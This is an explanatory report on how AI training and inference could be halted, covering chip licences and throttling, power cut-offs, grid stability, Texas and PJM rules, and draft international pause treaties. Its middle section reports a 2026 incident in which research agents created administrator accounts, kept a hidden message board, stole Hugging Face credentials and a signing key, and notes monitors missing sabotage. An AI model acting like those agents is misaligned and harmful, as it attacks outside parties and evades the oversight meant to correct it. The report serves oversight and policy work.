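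Ma and Forzani leave open how to detect that something is wrong. They suggest either a detector on the chip, which would depend on advances in understanding what models do internally, or a signed command from a trusted authority. Checking the signature would probably take most of the response time, since the control itself switches in one clock cycle. They also assume that no software can reach the controls and that nobody can alter the circuits.

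### Chips that need a licence

A licensed chip works only while it has valid permission to run. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes putting a security module on every high-performance AI chip sold for data centres. The module would check that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, is genuine and up to date. It would also check the chip's licence where one is required, and block the chip if either check failed.

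Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a simpler design that a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update. It works as follows:

1. A regulator issues a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
2. When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and looks for an unused licence. The licence must name that chip, have a higher serial number than any it has used before, and carry a valid signature.
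3. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error and performs no computation.
4. If there is one, the chip permanently records the serial number, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to the second step.

Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 cycles, which would last an A100 about eight days. Cycles measure running time rather than work, so the same licence may allow twice as many operations in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes counting operations instead, which fits a compute threshold better but requires a more sophisticated meter.

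Proposals differ on what should happen when a licence lapses. Petrie's chip stops completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for either a shutdown or reduced capacity. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which the chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that level, the 29-day run would take almost eight years. One lapsed licence could also hold up an entire training cluster, because the chips wait for the slowest one at every step. To avoid accidental interruptions, Petrie suggests storing several licences on each chip.

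Those stored licences delay a deliberate halt. The regulator can't order a chip to stop at once. It can only decline to renew the chip's licence, and the chip keeps working until its allowance runs out. With eight-day licences and no spares, chips would stop an average of four days after the decision, and with one spare each, about twelve days after. An owner could extend the delay by saving up licences. Petrie proposes that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

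Shorter licences would give a faster halt but create more work. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 12,000 licences a day if each lasted eight days, or 2.4 million a day if each lasted an hour. Memory on the chip may also limit how short licences can be, since Petrie estimates that existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits for recording licences permanently. If each licence used up one bit and a chip had 100 to spare, licences would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years of use. The chip could instead send the regulator a fresh request whenever it needed more time, which avoids the permanent record but makes the system more complicated.

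Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. Public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100 already has most of the necessary features, including checks that prevent an owner from installing altered or outdated firmware. There are also commercial precedents, since Intel sells processors with features that customers can unlock by buying a licence, and NVIDIA restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021. But CNAS warns that manufacturers don't usually design such features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

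*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) develops the idea into a more secure design with thousands of independent security blocks on each chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and needs its own authorisation, so disabling one block would not unlock the chip. According to Ansari, 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, although protecting such small blocks against physical attack may require more space than that. An alternative design puts one supervising processor inside a tamper-proof case. That processor is easier to protect, but a single successful attack on it would defeat the whole system.

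### Disconnecting the building

Cutting the electricity works on any chip and doesn't depend on software that an AI system might have altered. But data centres have batteries and generators to keep the computers running when the grid fails, so whoever orders the halt must make sure that these and any on-site power plant shut down too.

A sudden power cut stops the cooling, other customers' work and the monitoring systems that might show what went wrong. It also erases anything held only in the computers' working memory. If there is time, it is better to save a checkpoint, end the jobs and then switch off the machines. Saved copies of the model survive either way, so somebody can restart it in another building unless the operator also controls access to those copies.

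Not every system depends on one building, either. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. This method leaves no single site to disconnect, though nobody knows whether it can match the largest training runs. The next section covers the effects on the grid and a utility's legal power to disconnect a customer.

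### Which mechanisms are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. The ratings below are for those that could stop or restrict computation.

| Rating | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Suspending cloud access; restricting exports of chips; requiring developers to register or report large runs |
| Near-term | Limiting the size of clusters through controls outside the chip |
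| Needs research and development | Off-switches built into chips; remote disablement; licences that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Requiring several parties to sign before a training run can start; limiting connections between chips from within the chips |

Suspending cloud access is the only mechanism rated deployable now that can stop a job already running. Export restrictions don't affect chips customers already have, and a reporting duty only produces records. Ansari's ratings came before the Princeton study, which adds a detailed circuit design for throttling but no working chip.

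Licensed chips would take years to have much effect. CNAS estimates that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure version, and Ansari cites a further four years for the chips to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Until then, an operator could keep using older chips that have no switch, unless their makers managed to add one through firmware.

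Ansari argues that a switch can be useful even if it can be defeated. A company must find it more expensive to defeat the switch than to comply. A government with specialist laboratories could probably defeat the switch on a single chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might find traces of it. A flaw introduced during design or manufacture is more worrying because it could affect every chip produced.

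### What the laboratories do

A shutdown can be slow even when the operator controls all the machines. In July 2026, OpenAI took ten days to find and stop every copy of the models involved. Staff stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after the alert on 19 July. On 20 July they blocked the test from running at all, closed 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, staff shut down one more version that they had missed.

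OpenAI has since set rules for responding to alerts from its monitoring software, which looks for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software finding a problem. The most serious alerts page security and research staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

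This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The staff who let the run continue after the June network scan would have had to show that the alert was false, and they could not have done so because the alert was correct.

The process could still be too slow for some attacks. If notification and investigation each took the full 30 minutes, the agents would have an hour to act. On 11 July, agents uploaded their specially built dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35, obtained secret information from its systems three minutes later and shared the stolen credentials at 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload. Halting them in time would have required an alert about their earlier behaviour, like the one OpenAI believes its current software would have raised.

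OpenAI describes "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as its end goal. In August it was building a system that would end an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond, along with tools to halt all jobs of a given kind across the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reported in September that the process still relied on people. OpenAI's published trigger for a shutdown is dangerous behaviour rather than a level of energy use or computation.

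The company also stopped some work by ordinary management decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

According to Axios, Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Its system can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Delaying an action is a useful alternative to stopping the agent entirely, because a person can examine one doubtful step while the agent's other work continues. However, the monitor must first recognise the dangerous step, and Anthropic's monitor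 often failed to do so in the tests described earlier.

### Stopping or slowing

Slowing a system is better than halting it when the evidence is uncertain and an outage would do harm. Cutting its speed by 80 per cent gives people five times as long to respond before it completes a given amount of work. But slowing it offers little protection against harm that takes only a few commands.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, would allow for both. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down. The government would also have to consider milder steps, including reducing the model's speed or computing resources, disabling one of its abilities, and moving users to a backup system or an earlier version. This last option suits services such as a hospital's, which may need to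 keep running but don't need the newest model. The bill was still in committee in September, according to The Next Web.

### When the signal fails

A safeguard also needs a default for when its meter breaks or a message doesn't arrive. A fail-closed design halts the system, while a fail-open design lets it continue. A licensed chip fails closed because it stops unless somebody renews its permission. A chip that waited for a shutdown command would fail open, and anyone who could block the command could keep the chip running.

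Fail-closed designs are therefore safer against an operator or AI system trying to avoid a halt, but they turn ordinary faults into outages. If the regulator's computers failed for two weeks, chips with eight-day licences and no spares would all stop during the first eight days. Spare licences would prevent this but would also slow a halt in an emergency. Failing closed is probably worth the occasional interruption for a training run, which can restart from a checkpoint. For a service that people depend on, a lost signal could trigger throttling or a switch to an earlier model instead of a full stop.

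### Waiting for a person

People can recognise a false alarm that software would act on, but they take time and sometimes decide wrongly, as OpenAI's staff did in June. One solution is for software to pause the run automatically and a person to decide whether to resume it. With three false alarms a day, as in the earlier example, and 30 minutes to clear each one, a training run would lose an hour and a half a day, about 6 per cent of its time. That is expensive on a large cluster but may be acceptable for a model that has already attacked other systems. The operator of a public service has better reason to wait for confirmation before halting it, or to slow it first.

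Restarting a run deserves at least as much care as stopping one. When OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, the people leading its response did not yet know about the agents' message board. OpenAI's new rules are meant to settle who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

### The switch as a target

Anyone who gains control of a shutdown system can use it to cause an outage or to prevent a halt. The danger grows with the number of machines one command can reach. An attacker could do little with a switch for a single job, but could use a switch for every chip from one manufacturer to disable hospitals, banks and laboratories in many countries at once. For this reason, Ansari expects many governments to reject a remote switch that another country controls.

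Dividing the authority reduces some of these risks and increases others. Petrie suggests requiring, for example, two thirds of the approved regulators to sign each licence. With six regulators, a thief would need four secret keys to forge a licence, but if three regulators were offline or refused to sign, no chip could renew its licence. If a shutdown command required the same four signatures, a thief would need four keys to cause a false halt, but three absent regulators could prevent a real one.

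AI agents may also attack the switch, as the theft of the package server's signing key suggests. Ma and Forzani propose putting the controls in circuits that software can't reach, but this protects only the last step. If the command to throttle comes from monitoring software on the same network as the agents, they can interfere with the monitor instead. The monitor and the key that authorises a halt therefore need to be out of the agents' reach, like the meter.

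## What does a sudden halt do to the power grid?

When a large data centre suddenly stops drawing electricity, the grid briefly has more power than its customers are using. Frequency and voltage rise until power stations cut their output. A large grid can absorb the loss of one site, but on 22 July 2026 about 3.8 gigawatts (GW) of load, mostly data centres, left the grid in Northern Virginia in about a minute and a half. A safeguard that halted several very large sites on one grid at once could have a similar effect.

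### Why supply has to match demand

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. Any mismatch changes the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 Hz in North America. Most power stations use heavy generators that spin in step with this frequency. If customers suddenly use less power, the turbines keep pushing as hard as before for a moment, the generators speed up, and the frequency rises. At first it rises at a rate of

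(f₀ × ΔP) ÷ (2 × E),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the surplus power and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. If a grid's machines store 2,000 gigawatt-seconds, losing 1 GW of load raises the frequency by 0.015 Hz per second. On a grid with a tenth of that stored energy, the same loss raises it ten times as fast. Controls on the power stations normally stop the rise within seconds. If they don't, generators may disconnect to protect themselves, and the surplus can turn into a shortage.

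Voltage is a more local problem. Power lines lose some voltage as current flows through them, and utilities compensate with devices called capacitor banks. When a large load vanishes, less current flows and the lines lose less voltage, but the capacitor banks keep boosting the voltage. High voltage can damage equipment and make other customers disconnect, which raises the voltage further.

### The event of 22 July 2026

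PJM Interconnection runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, according to Utility Dive. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, where the utility Dominion Energy serves the world's largest cluster of data centres. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides with preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, describes the sequence of events.

At 07:56:09, a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its fitting, apparently because poorly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. Protective equipment cut off the resulting short circuit within two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. It then switched the line back on several times, because many faults, such as those from lightning, clear by themselves. This fault persisted, so each attempt caused another short circuit.

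At 07:56:33, after three failed attempts to reconnect the line, data centres using 2,970 megawatts (MW) switched to backup power. The voltage rose, and at 07:57:40 another 1,099 MW of demand left the grid. PJM attributes this second wave to the high voltage. Two more failed attempts to reconnect the line in the preceding 15 seconds may also have contributed.

Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM's exports to neighbouring grids jumped from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in half a minute, so the neighbours initially absorbed much of the surplus. Some capacitor banks switched off automatically, and operators took further steps to lower the voltage. PJM also told power stations to produce less. PJM brought the imbalance back within the permitted limit in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of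 power roiled largest US electric grid* that a private company's sensors had recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

Published figures for the lost load range from 3 to 4 GW. The lowest, more than 3 GW, came from PJM's first public statement, as cited by Owens, the founder of a data platform on energy and AI. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) also used this figure. PJM later settled on about 3.8 GW, which matches the fall in demand across its whole grid.

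| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 3,000 MW | PJM's first public estimate |
| 3,779 MW | Fall in demand across PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in demand in Dominion's zone, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
| 4,069 MW | Sum of the two waves in Dominion's timeline |

The early estimate was a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the later ones. The other three differ by less than 8 per cent, probably because the readings cover different areas and moments. Some data centres may also have returned to the grid before others left. The clock times also differ. PJM's total had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. "About 3.8 GW" is a fair summary until the companies publish final findings. That was nearly 4 per cent of PJM's demand and 22 per cent of demand in Dominion's zone.

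In August, PJM said the event had caused no significant reliability problems. In November, when it asked for new rules, it called such events serious threats to the grid. Both statements can be true, since the grid coped with this loss but might not cope with a much larger one. PJM had an obvious reason to stress the danger in November, but the events have also grown. Northern Virginia's data centres had caused two earlier losses of about 1,500 MW each, in July 2024 and February 2025.

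### What went wrong in 2024

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the grid, investigated the first of these. NERC's *Incident Review* explains how a failed lightning arrestor on a 230-kilovolt line led to six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds and lowered the local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

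| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fault | Failed lightning arrestor | Loose conductor |
| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Peak frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Load back on the grid | Mostly after several hours | Within 30 minutes |

In both cases, a part on the line failed, the protective equipment cleared the short circuits as designed, and the data centres disconnected themselves. Their owners told NERC that many sites count voltage disturbances. A typical site moves to backup power after three within a minute and stays there until staff reconnect it by hand. In 2024, the third disturbance came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment.

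The same rule would explain much of the 2026 sequence, in which the line short-circuited four times in about 21 seconds before the first wave. So far, PJM has said only that the data centres' sensitivity to voltage was the likely cause.

The counting rule is itself an automatic safeguard with a trip threshold. It makes sense for a single owner protecting expensive computers from an unreliable supply. But many nearby sites use similar thresholds and experience the same disturbance, so they all disconnect from the grid at once. A safeguard against dangerous AI could fail in the same way if many sites used the same settings and a grid disturbance distorted their power readings. A short delay would prevent some of these false trips. Even a one-second delay would have outlasted every voltage dip in the 2024 event.

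### Backup power keeps the computers running

A data centre that switches to backup power stops drawing from the grid, just as if it had shut down, but its computers keep working. NERC describes two common backup arrangements. In one, batteries take over immediately and last long enough for generators to start. In the other, a heavy flywheel keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine takes over. After a brief dip, a battery system usually returns to the grid by itself, while staff usually have to reconnect a flywheel system.

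About 3.8 GW of load therefore left the grid in July without a general halt in computing. Cutting the grid connection to stop a training run would cause a sudden loss of load on the grid, but the run would continue until the generators ran out of fuel.

### Rules for staying connected

Six days before the July event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, ordered NERC to write standards for data centres and similar loads. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the first standards and asked for a plan for further standards by March 2027.

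NERC's standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The drafts NERC published for comment cover data for planning studies, communication with grid operators, and the coordination of protective equipment (NERC, 2026). NERC's draft registration rules apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 50 MW would supply about 36,000 H100s.

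NERC's first phase doesn't require sites to stay connected during a brief disturbance, which is called ride-through. NERC expects to add that requirement in 2027. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* notes that a NERC draft paper recommends starting with the rule adopted by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid.

PJM wants to act sooner. PJM (2026) proposed on 16 November that, from 16 January 2027, computing sites of 50 MW or more must ride through voltage and frequency disturbances. New sites would have to show compliance before connecting. Existing sites would have a year to comply, which matters because PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load. PJM believes that compliance with these rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. That is plausible, because the original fault cleared quickly and most of the disturbance came from the data centres' response to it.

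Ride-through rules address unplanned disconnection. They barely cover how fast an operator may deliberately shut down a healthy site, which is a matter of ramp rate, the speed at which a site's power use rises or falls. In a June order quoted in PJM (2026), FERC expressed concern that PJM's tariff lacked both ride-through and ramp-rate rules. PJM's November proposal covers only ride-through, with ramp-rate rules to follow.

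### Existing powers to cut a data centre's electricity

Governments and grid operators can already make data centres reduce their power use in an emergency. The clearest example is the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (SB 6), passed in 2025, which contains several separate powers.

SB 6 sets standards for customers who request a new or larger connection that would bring a single site above 75 MW, though the state's utility commission may choose a lower threshold. Such a site must disclose any backup generators that can supply at least half of its demand but can't export power to the grid. When electricity runs short, ERCOT must use nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market before it can have the utility order these customers to run their generators or reduce their load. A data centre that chooses to run its generators can keep computing at full speed.

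A different part of the law requires utilities to prepare for cutting a customer's power use. Before a utility connects a customer at transmission voltage, the high voltage that the largest sites use, it must have a procedure and any necessary equipment for reducing that customer's load during a power shortage. The requirement applies to loads connected after 31 December 2025, except for certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. It has no 75 MW minimum, although summaries of the law often treat the two provisions as one. The utility must try to coordinate the reduction with the customer where feasible.

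SB 6 also covers new large customers that plan to share a site with an existing power station. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effect on the grid, and the commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or set conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement counts as approved. The commission can require the data centre to reduce its load during certain events. If the power station's output was previously available to the grid, the commission must also ensure that the station makes at least as much available before an expected emergency.

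ERCOT must offer to pay sites of 75 MW or more that volunteer to reduce demand in an emergency. These sites get at least 24 hours' notice, so the program is useful during a forecast cold spell but far too slow for stopping a dangerous AI system.

PJM tried to go further with a plan to cut power to some new data centres before other customers. POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* describes the plan, which PJM filed in August 2026. It would have applied to new sites of at least 50 MW that entered service after 1 June 2027 without enough new generating capacity to meet their demand. In a shortage, PJM would first have used available power stations and reduced some exports. It could then have cut the unmatched part of the new sites' demand before calling on existing customers who had agreed to reductions. For a 200 MW site with 150 MW of new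 capacity, PJM could have cut 50 MW.

In October, FERC rejected most of the plan. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that the commission found the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) adds that the decision leaves the issue largely to the states. PJM still has its older emergency measures. The last one listed in PJM's *A Reliability Framework for Rapid Large Load Growth* is a "manual load dump", in which PJM has customers cut off.

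All these powers exist to maintain the electricity supply. They are triggered by a shortage of electricity, regardless of what the computers are doing, so they would not stop a data centre from training a prohibited model on a mild day with power to spare. They do show that the equipment and chain of command for cutting off a large site can exist, which matters to anyone who would use grid access as a tool of AI policy.

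### Lowering the load gradually

A 2025 field test in Phoenix, Arizona, showed that software can reduce the power used by AI work without stopping it. The start-up Emerald AI, working with NVIDIA and others, cut a 256-GPU cluster's power use by 25 per cent for three hours while keeping the slowdown within agreed limits. Emerald AI sells this software, and NVIDIA, which has invested in the company, sells the chips, so both would benefit if utilities connected flexible data centres sooner. The test was also small. At one kilowatt per chip, the reduction was 64 kilowatts, and a 1 GW site would use almost 4,000 times as much power as the cluster.

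If a regulator orders a 1 GW site to stop and the operator cuts the power at once, the grid has a 1 GW surplus within a fraction of a second. The eastern grid would probably cope, since it absorbed a larger sudden loss of demand in 2024, although the voltage near the site could jump. The danger would be much greater on a smaller grid, or if four such sites stopped together.

If the operator instead lowers the load by 50 MW a minute, the shutdown takes 20 minutes and power stations can reduce their output to match. In July, PJM brought a surplus of nearly 4,000 MW back within its limit in nine minutes, so 50 MW a minute should be easy for a grid of that size. Four sites doing this at the same time would reduce demand by 200 MW a minute.

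The gradual shutdown uses about 167 megawatt-hours, the same as running at full power for ten minutes. A site full of H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 1.7 × 10^23 operations with that energy, less than 0.2 per cent of a run of 10^26, so the delay hardly matters for a cap on training. But it could matter a great deal if AI agents were attacking other systems, since OpenAI's agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face three minutes after uploading their dataset.

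The operator can avoid this conflict by stopping the dangerous work immediately and lowering the site's power use more slowly. Ending the jobs still causes a sudden drop in demand, because idle chips draw much less power. If GPUs account for 41 per cent of the site's electricity and their draw falls by 80 per cent, the site sheds about 330 MW almost at once, before the cooling and other equipment slow down. To soften the drop, the operator could run harmless filler calculations and gradually reduce them, or let batteries absorb the surplus. Batteries that covered the whole 20-minute decline would need room for the same 167 megawatt-hours.

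Filler calculations would complicate verification, because an outside meter would show the chips still working after the halt. The verifier would need another way to confirm that the prohibited job had ended, such as checking what the chips were running. Agreeing on the filler program in advance would make that check easier.

Restarting should also be gradual. If a 1 GW site came back all at once, the grid would be short of power and its frequency would fall. NERC advises grid operators to include ramp rates for reconnection in their agreements with large customers. At 50 MW a minute, the site would take 20 minutes to return to full power.

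## Who could order and enforce a halt across companies and countries?

An operator can stop its own jobs and a utility can disconnect a site, but no international body can order developers in several countries to stop training. Three publications from 2025 describe what such a power would require. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* proposes putting controls in AI chips, their supply chain and the law. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list the tools a halt might need and rate each one's readiness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full draft treaty.

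These three opinions are not independent. Barnett and colleagues also co-wrote the draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence. Most of the pause button's mechanisms come from earlier MIRI work.

### The pause button

Al Ramiah and colleagues want the halt to trigger when training exceeds a set number of operations, because tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They mention 10^25 operations, a figure from existing proposals, but don't set their own threshold. An expert panel would revise the threshold, using ability tests to see when developers had reached the same performance with less computation.

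Monitoring would begin at the factory, where manufacturers would give each chip a cryptographic identity and enter it in a global registry with its owner, location and declared purpose. Cloud companies would check who their largest customers were and what they planned to do, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. Inspectors would compare the registry with factory output and with the chips they found in data centres.

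The first response to a breach would be automatic. The chip would halt at its limit, or its licence would run out. Governments could then fine the operator, bar it from cloud services, cut off its supply of chips or impose sanctions. To show how large such fines can be, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks.

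A body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, could set the limits, and national regulators could enforce them. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open whether this body would be a treaty organisation or a looser alliance of chip-producing countries.

They also propose limiting the connections between chips. Such limits could be ready within a year but may not be useful for long. Researchers at Google DeepMind have already shown that distributed training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need.

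### The tools a halt would need

Barnett and colleagues compare five plans, including two of their own. One applies if governments act only after an AI system has done serious harm. The plan sets no numerical threshold in advance because the emergency itself triggers it. Authorities would first shut down the dangerous system, then monitor large computers worldwide, strictly limit training, and switch off chips whose work they could not check.

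Their other plan would stop the production of new AI chips, which depends on a few dozen advanced factories. Rival governments could use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that production had stopped, without working out what any chip was computing. However, existing chips would keep running, so the plan becomes less effective the longer governments wait. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years.

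The other three plans differ on who should have authority. *A Narrow Path* relies on national licensing and a treaty, while *Keep the Future Human* relies on caps built into hardware. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, each state deters the others by threatening to sabotage any AI project it considers destabilising, and there is no common authority.

Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or defining a compute threshold. They think gathering chips into declared data centres would take significant work. They give their lowest grade, for tools without a working prototype, to chips that report their own location or enforce limits and to software that monitors what a chip is running.

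They give their highest grade to data-centre-level monitoring, which includes identifying the work from outside measurements. That seems too generous, since the power-meter method described earlier has been tested at that scale only in simulation.

They also consider what happens if a dangerous system escapes. Shutting it down is fairly simple while it runs only in data centres, but may be impossible if copies have spread to personal computers. They list drastic options for further research: switching off parts of the power grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, or releasing cyber weapons.

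### The draft treaty

Besides monitoring training from 10^22 operations and banning it above 10^24, the treaty covers existing models, many of which far exceed the upper limit. Developers could train these models further with at most 10^23 additional operations.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, so a cluster too small to be monitored could not break it quickly.

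Before a training run between the two thresholds, the developer would hand over its code and data and estimate how many operations the run would use. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only training methods on an approved list. The treaty would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, because such progress would make the thresholds less effective.

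An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. Under it, a technical body would coordinate inspections and could pause a monitored run that showed worrying abilities. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

If the council found a breach, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. The treaty's last resort is "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

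### One breach, from detection to halt

Suppose a member country other than the United States or China hides 10,000 H100s in a disused factory and begins a prohibited training run. If the cluster uses 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, as Scher and colleagues assume, it performs about 10^19 operations per second and passes 10^24 total operations in about 28 hours.

| Step | What happens | Does it depend on tools not yet built? |
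|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites spot the site's waste heat, or a whistleblower reports it | No |
| Complaint | The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain | No |
| Order to inspect | The Executive Council agrees unanimously | No |
| Entry | The country admits inspectors within 24 hours; until then, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site | No |
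| Identifying the work | Inspectors establish whether the chips are training a model and how large the run is | **Yes**, unless the operator cooperates |
| Halt | The government orders the operator to stop, and staff switch off the chips | No by hand; **yes** by remote command |
| Refusal | Other countries impose sanctions, then consider sabotage, seizure or attack | No |
| Keeping it stopped | Inspectors stay on site or supervise the chips' removal | No in person; **yes** by remote monitoring |

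The missing tools matter little in this case because an undeclared cluster of that size is itself a breach, whether or not inspectors can prove that it was training anything. They would matter much more if the operator hid the run among ordinary work in a declared data centre. Under the treaty, any chips whose use inspectors can't verify would be switched off. That would prevent a missed breach, but it could also stop a lot of lawful work until verification improves.

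The timetable is slow compared with the run. If the accused government takes its full five days and inspectors enter a day later, the cluster will have performed about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit. A country with good evidence could request an inspection at once, but the cluster could still perform 8.6 × 10^23 operations in the 24 hours allowed for entry.

The low threshold makes this delay less dangerous. Developers had already trained models with more than 10^24 operations when Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty, and this cluster would need 116 days to reach 10^26. Inspectors could arrive after the breach but long before the run reached the size of a recent frontier model. The threshold would offer less protection if the operator had found a much more efficient training method.

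The procedure has a more serious weakness if the factory is in the United States or China. An inspection needs both countries' agreement, so the accused country could block it. The other country would then have only its own intelligence services, diplomatic pressure and the threat of Protective Actions, and an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Electricity as an added lever

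Large AI sites also depend on electricity, which governments already control closely. Horn, in *Ulrik Horn's Shortform*, sees an opportunity for AI safety policy because electricity makes up about a quarter of a data centre's costs and several government agencies regulate the grid. Advocates of this approach in 2026 present it as an addition to controls on chips and models, since it would fail for different reasons than those controls.

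The least intrusive step is to require disclosure from companies requesting very large power connections. They would have to name the site's owners and main customers, state whether they would train frontier models there, and list any backup power that could keep the computers running after a disconnection. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec already has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining of 50 kilowatts or more, and it can charge customers differently if they requested power for another purpose and then used it for mining.

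Regulators could go further and make a data centre's grid connection depend on safety checks. Grid operators aren't qualified to judge an AI model, so a specialist authority would confirm that the site was secure and that its shutdown procedure worked. Governments already attach other conditions to data centres. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), Ireland's grid operator has restricted new connections around Dublin, and Singapore ended a moratorium only after introducing strict efficiency standards. Both policies show that a government can delay a data centre, though neither concerns dangerous AI.

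The strongest step is emergency interruption. Hydro-Québec's mining customers must cut their demand to 5 per cent of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. The same terms would delay a 29-day training run by less than two weeks. An authority to stop dangerous AI would therefore need to allow longer interruptions, with rules on who could order them and on what evidence. One advantage over software controls is that an AI system that had taken over a site's computers would still need somebody to restore the electricity.

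Advocates admit that an operator could escape these measures by generating its own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines, by moving to a country with weaker rules, or by dividing the computation among many sites. The 140-megawatt cluster from the earlier example, if split evenly among three sites, would draw less than 47 megawatts at each, below the 50-megawatt threshold in NERC's draft registration rules. Rules on private generation and on total computing across sites would close some of these gaps, but they would require the regulator to do much more than manage the grid.

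Cutting a site's power could also interrupt services for hospitals or banks that use the same building. Disclosure is therefore the most promising of the three steps. It costs little, gives inspectors records to compare with chip registries, and would show officials what else they would switch off in an emergency.

### Objections to central control

The draft treaty would concentrate power in the United States and China. They alone would amend the rules, settle disputes and judge whether an attack on another country's data centre had been justified, while other members could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because a superintelligence under its developer's control could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. Only readers who think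 somebody may soon build such a system will find this argument persuasive.

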